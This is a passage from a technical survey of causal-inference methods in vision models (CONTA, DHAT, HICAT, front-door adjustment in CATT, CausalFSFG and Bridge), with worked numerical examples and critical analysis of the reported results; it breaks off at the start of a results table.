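CONTA, DHAT and HICAT treat the image background as the confounder. The background is visible in the image, unlike the style in CausalAdv, which is whatever the label layer does not use. CONTA adjusts for the background with the back-door formula, but its task is segmentation and it involves no attacker. DHAT and HICAT are defences that work within adversarial training. They use a much simpler operation, subtracting the scores that the network gives to the background alone.

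### CONTA: adjusting for context in segmentation

Labelling every pixel of a 500 × 500 photograph by hand takes about an hour and a half, while listing its objects takes seconds. Weakly supervised segmentation therefore tries to learn pixel masks from image labels alone. The usual pipeline trains a classifier on the labels and computes a class activation map (CAM), a heat map of the regions that raise a class's score. It then expands the hottest regions into rough masks, called pseudo-masks, and trains a segmentation network on them as if they were correct.

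Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, blamed context for the errors in these masks. If most photographs of horses also show a rider, the classifier can treat the rider as evidence for "horse", and the heat map extends across the boundary between them. The mask of a sofa includes part of the floor for the same reason. Context can also make a mask too small. A car's windows reflect different surroundings in every photograph, so the classifier relies on the wheels and the mask omits the windows.

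Their causal graph is

$$C \to X,\qquad C \to M \leftarrow X,\qquad X \to Y \leftarrow M$$

where C is the context, meaning the usual arrangement of objects in a scene, and M is the form that context takes in one image, such as the rough shape and position of a car on a road. The path X ← C → M → Y lets pixels correlate with a label they have nothing to do with. Unlike the graph behind CausalAdv, this one has an arrow from the image to the label, so intervening on the image can change the label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers draw the arrow the other way, but believe this is right only for labels as simple as handwritten digits. Back-door adjustment then gives

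$$P(Y|do(X)) = \sum_c P\big(Y|X, M=f(X,c)\big)\,P(c)$$

The datasets do not record contexts, so CONTA approximates them by averaging, for each of the n classes, the masks of all training images that contain the class. The average for cars, for example, is a blurred template of where cars tend to appear and what shape they have. CONTA uses these templates, c₁ to c_n, as the values of C and gives each a probability of 1/n.

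Computing the sum exactly would take n passes through the network for every image. CONTA averages the templates first and runs the network once on the result, an approximation that moves the sum from the output to the features. If X_m is the mask that the current segmentation network predicts for the image, the averaged context is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, c_i\,\frac{1}{n},\qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_1X_m)^\top(W_2c_i)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

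where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and α_i measures how well template i matches the image.

This step weakens the causal interpretation. The factor 1/n only scales the whole sum, so the weights that distinguish the templates are the α_i, which depend on the image. They behave more like P(c|x) in the formula for observation than like P(c) in back-door adjustment. The uniform prior also departs from back-door adjustment, which uses the real frequency of each context. Zhang and colleagues chose it to avoid depending on the statistics of the dataset. In *Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (2023), Shao, Luo and colleagues reused the graph and formula for drawing boxes around objects, but justified the uniform prior on the grounds that their classes were roughly equal in size.

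The templates require masks, which the method is supposed to produce, so CONTA works in rounds. It trains the classifier with M as an extra input (empty the first time), turns the heat maps into pseudo-masks and trains a segmentation network on them. It then averages that network's predicted masks into new templates, computes a new M for each image and starts again. Zhang and colleagues added CONTA to four segmentation methods. Quality peaked after three rounds for three of them and after two for the fourth.

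They measured segmentation by mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area covered by either, averaged over classes. On the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes, CONTA raised the four methods' scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The best of them, SEAM, rose from 64.3% to 66.1%, compared with 80.8% for a network trained on full pixel labels. On the larger MS-COCO dataset, the gains were 0.8 to 1.3 points. As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave SEAM's classifier the predicted mask itself in place of M, and the score fell to 64.0%. The templates therefore contribute something the mask alone does not, but this does not show that the gain comes from removing confounding. Zhang and colleagues consider the approximation of the confounder to be CONTA's main limitation.

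The CONTA paper does not test the method under adversarial attack. There is also little reason to expect robustness as a by-product, because CONTA uses its adjusted classifier only to make training masks. The final network is an ordinary segmentation network trained in the ordinary way, and Crawford and colleagues' experiment with "robust" training images suggests that cleaner training data alone would not protect it. CONTA's results support the claim that context misleads classifiers about which pixels belong to an object, but they don't show whether correcting for context stops an attacker.

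### Inverse adversarial examples

The route from background to adversarial training runs through a weakness of TRADES, which pulls the prediction on an attacked image towards the prediction on the clean one. If the network gets the clean image wrong, TRADES pulls towards a wrong answer. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, replaced the clean image with an inverse adversarial example, an image perturbed within a small budget to make the network *more* confident of the true label. The basic recipe is PGD with the sign of the step reversed:

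$$\check x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\check x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, \check x^t, y))\big)$$

Their method, UIAT (universal inverse adversarial training), saves time by learning one such perturbation for each class, with a budget of 4/255, and updating it once per batch. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a Kullback–Leibler term that pulls the prediction on that image towards the prediction on the inverse example. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, UIAT reached 85.01% clean accuracy and 49.11% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.45% and 48.88% for TRADES. When Dong and colleagues attacked the networks with budgets above 8/255, TRADES did better.

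Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), a different group from the inventors of CausalAdv and CONTA, asked in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* where the extra confidence comes from. They computed heat maps on a small subset of ImageNet with Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that uses gradients. As the inverse perturbation grew, the heat map of a UIAT network increasingly overlapped with the background. Its overlap with the foreground was no better than that of a network trained with standard adversarial training. They compare this reliance on the background to identifying a sheep by the grass.

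Their definitions do not quite support that comparison, because "foreground" means the pixels with high activation and "background" those with low activation, not regions that a person outlined. The measurement shows the heat map spreading into areas that the network had used little before, which could include the sheep's legs as well as the grass.

They also argue that the shift is harmful because stronger inverse perturbations widen the gap between UIAT's robust accuracy on training and test images. The table behind this claim has errors. The column for PGD accuracy on test images contains clean accuracies, and the row for UIAT at 4/255 repeats another method's figures for AutoAttack and the gap. The rows for 8/255 and 12/255 are still consistent with the claim, with AutoAttack accuracy falling from 51.33% to 50.85% and the gap widening from 11.54 to 14.43 points.

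### DHAT: subtracting the background

DHAT, short for debiased high-confidence adversarial training, keeps the inverse example but removes the background's contribution from the target. It computes a Grad-CAM map of the clean image and blacks out the pixels of the inverse example where the map exceeds a threshold. It then runs the network on what is left. If ž are the logits (the raw scores before the softmax) of the full inverse example and ž_B those of its background, the new target is

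$$\check z^* = \check z - \check z_B$$

The Kullback–Leibler term now pulls the prediction on the attacked image towards the softmax of ž* instead of ž.

Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained this way still responded strongly to the background of inverse examples, so they added a second term, foreground logit orthogonal enhancement (FLOE):

$$L_{FLOE} = -\left\|\check z - \frac{\check z\cdot\check z_B}{\|\check z_B\|^2}\,\check z_B\right\|$$

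The fraction times ž_B is the projection of ž onto the background logits, the part of ž that lies along their direction. The norm measures the size of the rest, and the minus sign makes training increase it. DHAT adds both terms, each with weight 1, to the standard adversarial training loss.

### HICAT: deciding how much to subtract

Luo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on DHAT, raise the objection to it that background often helps classification. They took 50 images from each ImageNet class, removed the background using masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell for a large share of the classes. For others, where the object fills most of the picture or is easy to recognise alone, it fell only slightly or rose. In one of their examples, an image of a snowplough, DHAT's confidence in the right label was 70.4% and HICAT's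 was 90.4%.

The losses are believable because a snowy road is good evidence that a large orange vehicle is a snowplough. The gains are less certain because each class has only 50 images. One image shifts a class's accuracy by two points, so chance alone would produce some small gains among 1,000 classes. Removing the background also produces images unlike those in training, which could lower accuracy even where context is useless.

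HICAT (high-confidence causally aligned training) responds by choosing the size of the subtraction for each image. Before adversarial training begins, it makes a second version x′ of each sampled training image, with the object replaced by Gaussian noise and the background intact. A fixed ResNet-18 then gives the probability of the true label for both versions, and HICAT computes

$$s^+ = \big[p(y|x) - p(y|x')\big]_+,\qquad s^- = \big[p(y|x') - p(y|x)\big]_+,\qquad b(x) = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi}$$

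where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero and ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Luo and colleagues read a positive b as a sign that the background is helpful or neutral, and a negative b as a sign that it misleads. A second ResNet-18, g, learns to predict b from the image, so that adversarial training doesn't have to repeat the comparison. The gate and the corrected target are

$$w(x) = \frac{1-g(x)}{2},\qquad \check z^* = \check z - w(x)\,\check z_B$$

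When g = −1, the gate is 1 and HICAT subtracts all of the background's effect, as DHAT does, but when g = 1, the gate is 0 and HICAT subtracts none of it. HICAT also multiplies FLOE by 1 − |g(x)|, so the term acts mainly on images where the background's role is unclear.

The score b does not support this interpretation, because it mostly reflects the sign of the difference in probability and not its size. At most one of s⁺ and s⁻ can be above zero, so b equals the difference divided by its absolute value plus ξ. Unless ξ is large, that is close to +1 or −1 for almost every image. Suppose the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 for the full photograph. Then b is close to +1 whether the pasture alone gets 0.05 or 0.85, and the gate stays shut even though 0.85 indicates the shortcut that causal defences are meant to prevent. The score is negative only if hiding the cow raises the probability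 of "cow".

That should be rare, and Luo and colleagues' own figures fit this. They report that g correlates with b at 0.89, with a mean squared error of 0.035, so the variance of b is at most 0.035/(1 − 0.89²), or about 0.17. If the scores are all near +1 or −1, then at least 95% of them have the same sign, presumably plus. HICAT would then subtract almost nothing from most targets and give FLOE a weight close to zero, which would make it nearly the same as UIAT. That is hard to reconcile with the gains Luo and colleagues report. Perhaps the code uses a larger ξ than the description suggests.

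### A worked correction

To illustrate the subtraction with invented numbers, suppose a photograph shows a cow in a pasture and the classes are cow, sheep and boat. The inverse example has the logits ž = (5, 3, 0). With the cow blacked out, the logits are ž_B = (2, 1.5, −1), because a pasture makes cows and sheep likely and boats unlikely. The table gives the target for several values of the gate.

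| Gate w | Corrected logits | Cow | Sheep | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no subtraction) | 5, 3, 0 | 87.6% | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 (HICAT with g = 0.5) | 4.5, 2.625, 0.25 | 85.6% | 13.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 (HICAT with g = −0.8) | 3.2, 1.65, 0.9 | 76.2% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| 1 (DHAT) | 3, 1.5, 1 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

"Cow" is still the most probable label in every row, but with less confidence. The probability of a boat rises from 0.6% to 10% because the subtraction also removes the background's evidence *against* boats. When the background supports the right label, as it does here, the correction tends to soften the target. Softer targets can regularise adversarial training however they are produced, so a useful control, which Luo and colleagues do not report, would soften UIAT's targets by the same amount without using the background.

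For the same numbers, the projection of ž onto ž_B is 2 × ž_B = (4, 3, −2), leaving a remainder of (1, 0, 2) with length √5 ≈ 2.24. If ž_B stays fixed, the quickest way to lengthen the remainder, and so lower the FLOE loss, is to extend it in its own direction. This raises the boat's logit twice as fast as the cow's. FLOE contains no label, so the other loss terms have to keep the network predicting the cow. Scaling up all the logits would also lower the FLOE loss without separating the classes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument assumes logits of a controlled size, and that FLOE only makes sense as an addition to the other terms.

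### Accuracy, ablations and cost

The main comparison uses a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack (AA), in per cent. Zhang and colleagues combined DHAT with CFA, an existing method that calibrates adversarial training separately for each class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | ImageNet clean | ImageNet AA |
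|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94 | 52.17 | 57.65 | 29.03 | 62.64 | 40.18 |
| DHAT | 83.95 | 53.10 | 59.14 | 30.17 | 65.90 | 41.70 |
| DHAT with CFA | 84.49 | 54.05 | 61.54 | 30.93 | 66.26 | 42.45 |
| HICAT | 85.92 | 54.56 | 62.38 | 31.24 | 67.12 | 42.85 |

Under AutoAttack, HICAT beats UIAT by 2.2 to 2.7 points and DHAT by 1.1 to 1.5, and its clean accuracy is also higher. Luo and colleagues leave DHAT with CFA out of their comparison. HICAT's lead over that version under AutoAttack is only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and under ten-step PGD HICAT trails it on all three datasets (61.87% against 62.67% on CIFAR-10, for example). Luo and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so a lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points may be noise.

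The evaluation of DHAT and HICAT is sounder than CausalAdv's in one respect, because they use masks and gates only during training. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with no extra component for an attacker to get around, so AutoAttack is a fair test. Increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowers HICAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.8 points, but AutoAttack lowers it by a further 6.6 points, so the PGD figures overstate its robustness.

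The claim that HICAT improves both clean and robust accuracy holds only against Luo and colleagues' own baselines. In their ablation with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full HICAT has 79.28% clean accuracy and 50.25% under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues had published 85.01% and 49.11% for UIAT with the same type of network and the same budget. Against UIAT, HICAT therefore gains 1.1 points of robust accuracy but loses 5.7 points of clean accuracy. Different training schedules probably explain much of this.

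The best evidence for HICAT's gate comes from the larger network. Fixing w at 0.5 for every image gives 52.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as DHAT's full subtraction. Using one gate value for each class gives 53.73%, and using one for each image gives 54.56%. The ResNet-18 ablation does not confirm this. The full HICAT's clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracies (79.28%, 57.21% and 50.25%) match those of the full DHAT in the earlier paper's ablation to the second decimal. Three exact matches are unlikely to be chance, so the row may be a copying error. If the figures are correct, the learned gate adds nothing on this network. Another row has the estimator switched on without either of the loss terms that use its output. It should equal the baseline, but it is half a point better under AutoAttack, which gives some idea of how much these figures vary even when training is effectively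 unchanged.

Some of the additional results show a pattern that separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce. Luo and colleagues tested MART (an older form of adversarial training), UIAT, DHAT and HICAT on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and on MNIST. For all four methods, AutoAttack accuracy is exactly 19.67 points higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and exactly 40.60 points higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 50,000 synthetic training images, seven of the eight methods score exactly 2.50 points higher on the larger network than on the smaller one. Luo and colleagues do not comment on these constant differences. Until someone explains them, these tables cannot count as independent support, and the main results need replication by another group.

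In another comparison, HICAT trained with 200,000 synthetic images reaches 61.32% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues reported the same accuracy for UIAT with a million synthetic images, and slightly lower clean accuracy (88.93% against HICAT's 90.61%). If both results are right, HICAT's advantage there is that it needs less data.

Training with DHAT or HICAT takes only slightly longer than with TRADES or UIAT. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, an epoch with the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 takes 0.161 hours for TRADES, 0.171 for UIAT, 0.173 for DHAT and 0.176 for HICAT. Over 100 epochs, HICAT takes about half an hour longer than UIAT. Training the estimator beforehand takes two and a half minutes on CIFAR-10 and about half an hour on ImageNet.

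### Masks from another network

HICAT needs a separate model to distinguish the object from the background. By default, it gets its masks by applying Grad-CAM to a ResNet-18 from RobustBench, pretrained to resist attacks. Better masks improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rises from 54.56% with Grad-CAM to 55.62% with SOLO, a segmentation network, and 56.10% with SAM. Clean accuracy also rises, from 85.92% to 87.42%.

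Luo and colleagues conclude that better segmentation improves robustness. But switching to SAM adds 1.5 points, slightly more than HICAT's whole lead over DHAT. Part of that gain could come from what SAM learned about objects from its own large dataset, which methods such as TRADES and UIAT don't draw on. Testing random masks of the same size, or masks shuffled between images, would show how much of the gain depends on separating the object from its background.

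The blacked-out image raises a related problem, because an accurate mask leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and a network may recognise a cow from its outline. The "background" logits would then include evidence about the object, which the method subtracts. Grad-CAM's rough masks are less prone to this than SAM's precise ones. SAM's better results suggest that the problem is not serious on CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 × 32 pixels, but this may not hold for larger images.

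### Does the background make a network easier to attack?

An attacker cannot necessarily exploit context that misleads a classifier. Removing a pasture would exceed the attacker's budget, so grass may be a *robustly* useful feature in the terms of Ilyas and colleagues. Fragile signals, which an attacker can reverse, can lie on the cow as easily as on the grass. Removing background signals therefore helps only to the extent that they are also fragile.

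Zhang et al. and Luo et al. offer as evidence the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 7.92 points for UIAT to 3.51 for DHAT and 2.86 for HICAT. The gap measures overfitting, though Zhang et al. say that it quantifies the strength of spurious correlations. If cows stand on grass as often in the test images as in the training images, a network that relies on grass does equally well on both and shows no gap. A small gap is welcome, but it cannot show that a network has stopped using the background.

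A direct test would be to confine the perturbation to background pixels and compare how much accuracy UIAT and HICAT lose. Another would be to paste the same objects onto unusual backgrounds before attacking them. Luo and colleagues report neither test. HICAT does do better than UIAT against their attacks made on one network and transferred to another, but those perturbations cover the whole image, and the tables again show nearly constant differences between methods.

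### Is subtracting logits a causal adjustment?

DHAT and HICAT come without a causal graph, and neither derives its subtraction from do(X=x). One can still ask what the subtraction computes. Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, so the corrected target for class k is proportional to

$$\frac{p(k|\check x)}{p(k|\check x_B)^{w}}$$

Suppose that the object O and the background B are independent given the label y. Then, by Bayes' rule, P(y|O, B) is proportional to P(y|O)P(y|B)/P(y). Dividing by P(y|B), as DHAT does with w = 1, leaves P(y|O)/P(y). If the classes are equal in size, this gives the same prediction as the object alone, so the division amounts to ordinary conditioning on less evidence. Back-door adjustment would combine the object with every background in the dataset and average the predictions, whereas DHAT and HICAT use each object only with its original background.

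The two can still give similar results if the logits are approximately a sum of a foreground part and a background part, as Luo and colleagues assume. Averaging the logits over all backgrounds would then leave the foreground part plus a fixed number for each class, and full subtraction would leave only the foreground part. Even then the match is approximate, because the formula averages probabilities rather than logits. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work on backgrounds to support this but do not check it on their own networks. The assumption seems doubtful for a network that was never trained on images with large holes.

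The subtraction does measure a causal effect in a narrower sense. Blacking out pixels is an intervention on the network's input, and with w = 1 the difference between the two sets of logits is the effect of the object's pixels on the output, given this background. But this is only an effect on the network's output, and it involves no confounder. With a gate between 0 and 1, the result is not the effect of any single intervention. HICAT's gate is better understood as a learned rule for how much to rely on the background.

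## CATT: front-door adjustment inside an attention layer

CATT (causal attention) uses front-door adjustment because it is meant for confounders that nobody can observe or even name. CONTA, DHAT and HICAT all need a representation of the confounder, either as averaged templates or as an image with its object removed. *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CATT for captioning images and answering questions about them. Neither the paper nor its supplement contains a test against adversarial attacks.

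### The front-door conditions and formula

Front-door adjustment comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His usual illustration is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and cancer (Y), where an unknown gene (U) might make people more likely both to smoke and to fall ill:

$$U \to X,\qquad U \to Y,\qquad X \to Z \to Y$$

Tar is the mediator here. The method works if four conditions hold:

- Z carries the whole effect of X on Y, so smoking causes cancer only through tar.
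- X and Z have no hidden common cause.
- Any hidden cause of Y influences Z only through X, so the gene affects tar only by making people smoke.
- Every value of Z occurs with every value of X, so some smokers have clean lungs and some non-smokers have tar.

The derivation takes the two links of the chain in turn. Between X and Z the only back-door path is X ← U → Y ← Z. It is closed because Y is a collider on it, so setting X changes Z exactly as observing X would suggest:

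$$P(z|do(x)) = P(z|x)$$

Between Z and Y there is an open back-door path, Z ← X ← U → Y. U is hidden, but X also lies on this path and is observed, so ordinary back-door adjustment works with X as the variable to average over:

$$P(y|do(z)) = \sum_{x'} P(y|z,x')\,P(x')$$

X affects Y only through Z, so the two links combine into the front-door formula:

$$P(y|do(x)) = \sum_z P(z|x) \sum_{x'} P(y|z,x')\,P(x')$$

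X has two roles. We set the value x, which affects only the mediator. The value x′ ranges over all values of X at their natural frequencies in the population and stands in for the hidden U.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population carries the gene. Smoking is more common among carriers (90%) than among the others (10%). Tar builds up in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and the probability of cancer is 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.4U, where Z is 1 if tar has built up and U is 1 for carriers, and both are otherwise 0. We then observe cancer in 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 78% of smokers and 22% of non-smokers. If everyone were made to smoke, half the population would still carry the gene, so the probability of cancer under do(X=1) is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%. Under do(X=0) it is 38%.

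Someone who doesn't know about the gene can recover these figures from data on smoking, tar and cancer alone. The table shows the probability of cancer in each observable group. Half the population smokes, so the last column is a plain average.

| | Non-smokers (x′ = 0) | Smokers (x′ = 1) | Average over x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tar (z = 0) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Tar (z = 1) | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

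Weighting the last column by how often smokers have tar gives 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. The weights for non-smokers give 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.38. Both results match the true effect.

### Two attention layers

An attention layer takes a query vector q and a list of value vectors v₁, v₂, …, each with a key vector kᵢ. It scores each value by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. In a captioning network, the values are features of regions that an object detector has found in the image, and the query summarises the sentence written so far. The network chooses the next word based mostly on the regions with the highest weights.

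The training data doesn't label which image region each word describes, so the network has to learn its attention weights from captions alone and picks up the dataset's biases. Many training captions describe a person riding a horse, so when an image shows a person driving a carriage, the network links the person to the horse and writes "riding". More data does not necessarily help. When LXMERT, a large network pretrained on images and text, was asked which sport was showing on a screen, it attended to the screen before pretraining. After pretraining, it attended to a man and answered "dancing" instead of "bowling". "Sport" and "man" occur together in the pretraining data 213 times as often as "sport" and "screen".

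In the causal graph for CATT, X is the input (the image, with a question if there is one), Z is what the attention layer selects from it, and Y is the word or answer. Yang and colleagues describe ordinary attention as computing Σ P(z|x)P(y|z), which they equate with P(y|x). That equation fails when there is a hidden confounder, because X then carries information about Y that Z lacks. In the smoking example, the sum is 0.68, while the observed value is 0.78 and the true value is 0.62. Their remedy replaces P(y|z) with P(y|do(z)), which gives the front-door formula whether or not the equation holds.

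CATT estimates the two sums with two attention layers:

$$P(Y|do(X)) \approx \mathrm{Softmax}\big[g(\hat Z,\hat X)\big],\qquad \hat Z=\sum_z P(z|h(X))\,z,\qquad \hat X=\sum_{x'} P(x'|f(X))\,x'$$

Here h and f turn the input into queries, and g is the rest of the network. In-sample attention, the ordinary layer described above, produces Ẑ using keys and values from the current image. Cross-sample attention produces X̂ using keys and values from a dictionary that represents the whole training set. Attending to every training image would take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues grouped the region features of all training images into 500 or 1,000 clusters with K-means. The cluster centres are the initial dictionary entries, which training then adjusts.

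Most snowboarders in the captioning data are men, for example, so a network can learn to output "man" when an image contains a snowboard. Cross-sample attention is supposed to pair the person with objects from other images, such as a bike, a mirror or a brush. The predictor would then have to base its choice between "man" and "woman" on the person.

### Departures from the formula

The formula weights x′ by P(x′), which is the same for every image. The resulting average is therefore also the same for every input, and that is how it removes the confounding. CATT's weights instead depend on the image through the query f(X). Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in the supplement, explaining that without a query X̂ would be the same vector for every input. In the smoking example, if the weights follow the input completely, so that x′ always equals x, the formula returns 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.46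 = 0.78, the confounded figure. If a smoker's weights put 70% on smokers instead of 50%, the result is 0.68. Attention gives high weight to entries that match the query, so CATT is likely to make this kind of error. CONTA has the same problem with its templates.

The dictionary is also a rough substitute for the population. Its entries represent regions or words, whereas x′ in the formula is a complete input. K-means produces one centre per cluster regardless of the cluster's size, and the attention weights are not adjusted for size. Training also changes the entries, so they may end up far from anything in the data.

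Moving the averages inside the softmax is a further approximation, which CONTA also uses to save computation. It replaces an average of probabilities with a normalised geometric mean, then assumes that averaging the inputs of g has the same effect as averaging its outputs. This assumption holds exactly only if g is linear. In the smoking example, the log-odds happen to be linear in z and x′, and the approximation has a small error, giving 0.644 instead of 0.620. In the larger networks, CATT replaces the first attention layer of a deep stack, so g includes many non-linear layers and nothing limits the error.

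CATT departs most seriously from the front-door formula in its training. Estimating the formula properly means fitting P(y|z,x′) to cases in which z and x′ occurred together, then averaging over x′. CATT averages first and trains the result to match the observed answer for each image. Those answers follow P(y|x), so training pushes the network's output towards P(y|x). In the smoking example, Ẑ is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers. Even with X̂ fixed, a predictor can tell the two groups apart by Ẑ, and cross-entropy training on observed cases leads it to predict 0.78 and 0.22. Real networks do not reach this optimum, so the design may still steer them away from some shortcuts, but nothing in the loss pushes them towards P(Y|do(X)).

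### Results in captioning and question answering

Yang and colleagues added CATT to three models: BUTD, a recurrent network with one attention layer; a Transformer, which consists mostly of attention layers; and LXMERT. For captioning, they used MS-COCO photographs and scored the captions with CIDEr-D, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. For question answering, they used VQA2.0, whose questions are about MS-COCO images.

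| Measure | BUTD | BUTD with CATT | Transformer | Transformer with CATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, CIDEr-D | 125.3 | 128.3 | 128.5 | 131.7 |
| VQA2.0 accuracy, all questions | 65.67% | 67.26% | 69.82% | 71.27% |
| VQA2.0 accuracy, number questions | 44.21% | 48.96% | 50.70% | 53.45% |
| Captions naming an absent object | 13.5% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy of gender words | 77% | 85% | 82% | 92% |

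With CATT, LXMERT's accuracy on VQA2.0 rose from 72.18% to 73.04%, a gain of 0.9 points. The baseline comes from LXMERT's released code. The original LXMERT paper reported 72.54%, and the gain over that figure is 0.5 points. CATT's 73.04% slightly exceeds the 72.91% of UNITER, a competing network pretrained on over twenty times as many images. On two other tests of visual reasoning, GQA and NLVR2, the gains over the released code were 1.2 and 1.6 points.

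The improvements are consistent, but the gains in accuracy are weak evidence of deconfounding. The test images and questions come from the same collections as the training data, so a habit such as writing "man" for a snowboarder helps on both. The best possible predictor on such a test uses the exact P(Y|X). A network that computed P(Y|do(X)) would lose some useful correlations, just as 62% is a poor forecast for an event that happens 78% of the time. The accuracy of gender words is a more direct measure of bias, though a network that is better at recognising images in general will also make fewer such mistakes. Yang and colleagues don't report a test in which the correlations differ between training and test data, which is the situation they describe in their introduction.

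The ablations vary the dictionary and whether the two attention layers share weights. Captioning results are CIDEr-D scores, and all other results are percentage accuracy.

| Variant | Captions, Transformer | VQA2.0, Transformer | VQA2.0, LXMERT | GQA, LXMERT | NLVR2, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CATT | 128.5 | 66.29 | 69.52 | 59.82 | 74.80 |
| Random initial dictionary | 129.8 | 66.56 | 69.81 | 60.14 | 75.22 |
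| Separate weights | 130.6 | 66.94 | 70.05 | 60.41 | 75.78 |
| 100 entries | 131.1 | 67.02 | 70.12 | 60.62 | 75.94 |
| 500 entries (full CATT) | 131.7 | 67.33 | 70.40 | 60.90 | 76.40 |

A dictionary that starts from random vectors contains no other samples to average over, yet it gives between a quarter and two fifths of the full gain. That part probably comes from the extra trainable memory. Starting from real cluster centres gives the rest, which fits the causal account, but the memory may also simply learn faster from a sensible starting point. Giving every entry a fixed weight equal to its cluster's share of the data, as in the formula, would distinguish these explanations, but the ablations do not include that variant.

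### Dataset bias and attackers

People sometimes call a method like CATT "robust" because it resists dataset bias. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) treat this kind of robustness and adversarial robustness as separate topics, and insist that a robustness study must specify what the model is robust against. A test for dataset bias measures average accuracy on images in which the usual correlations have changed, such as images of women on snowboards. Unlike an attacker, the people who collect these images don't use the network to select or alter them.

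Success at one is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. A small perturbation cannot add or remove a snowboard, or the grass behind a cow, but it can alter the features of the person. CATT receives its region features from a separate object detector, so an attack that corrupts the detector's output affects both attention layers. It could also change the query, and therefore the weights on the dictionary. The front-door formula gives no protection here, because it takes x as given and does not limit how much P(z|x) changes when x changes slightly.

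Like CONTA's, CATT's results are evidence about bias in another task. Front-door adjustment was tested under attack later, in CausalPC, a method for 3D point clouds.

### Later image models: CausalFSFG and Bridge

Researchers have since applied CATT's pair of sums to other tasks. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) uses it to answer questions about videos, and *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024) uses it for agents that navigate by following written instructions. Two newer models work on images alone.

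CausalFSFG (Yang, Xu and Peng, 2025) classifies closely related categories, such as species of birds, from one or five labelled examples each. Its assumed confounder is the chance selection of the few classes and images given to the network. The mediator consists of features from four depths of the network, with learned weights in place of P(z|x). The method replaces the average over x′ with the sum of two averages, one over the labelled examples and one over the images to be classified. Each average is already a probability, so the sum can reach 2, and a factor of one half seems to be missing.

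The network computes neither term as an average over other inputs. For the images to be classified, it amplifies the strongest positions in each image's own feature map. For the labelled examples, it reconstructs the image's features from those of each candidate class and assigns the image to the class that fits best. This comparison is the classification step, which any few-shot method has to perform in some way.

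With one labelled example per class and a small network, CausalFSFG recognised birds with 81.94% accuracy, against 79.08% for Bi-FRN, the best earlier method compared. With a ResNet-12, the figures were 87.05% and 85.44%. The gains on dogs and cars were similar or smaller, and on cars, CausalFSFG with the small network scored 1.3 points below C2-Net with one example per class. Yang, Xu and Peng cropped the bird photographs using hand-drawn boxes, which removes much of the background before the method is applied. They still found errors in which a conspicuous background misled the network when the bird was hard to make out. They report no tests with adversarial perturbations.

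Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *Bridge* to detect objects in scenes unlike those it was trained on. They built it on large pretrained vision networks, whose weights they left unchanged. Their example of confounding is a bicycle next to a pedestrian. A detector trained on about 3,000 street scenes labelled the bicycle "rider" with 57% confidence, because bicycles and people so often appear together.

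Bridge estimates both averages with a small set of K learned basis vectors, fewer than the number of feature channels. If B is the matrix of these vectors and X_q the image's features after a learned reweighting of positions, the estimate is

$$X_q\,B^\top (BB^\top)^{-1} B$$

Bridge's estimate of the average over x′ is the projection of the current image's features onto the space that the basis vectors span. The basis vectors are learned from the whole training set, but the features come from the current image alone. The estimate therefore changes with the image, whereas the exact average would be the same for every image, as it would for CATT.

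Hong and colleagues trained on one kind of scene and tested on another, a kind of test the CATT paper doesn't include. They also built an attention-based version of front-door adjustment, following the navigation method, and gave it the same pretrained network, DINOv3. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, which measures how accurately a model finds and names objects.

| Change from training to test | No adjustment | Attention version | Bridge |
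|---|---|---|---|
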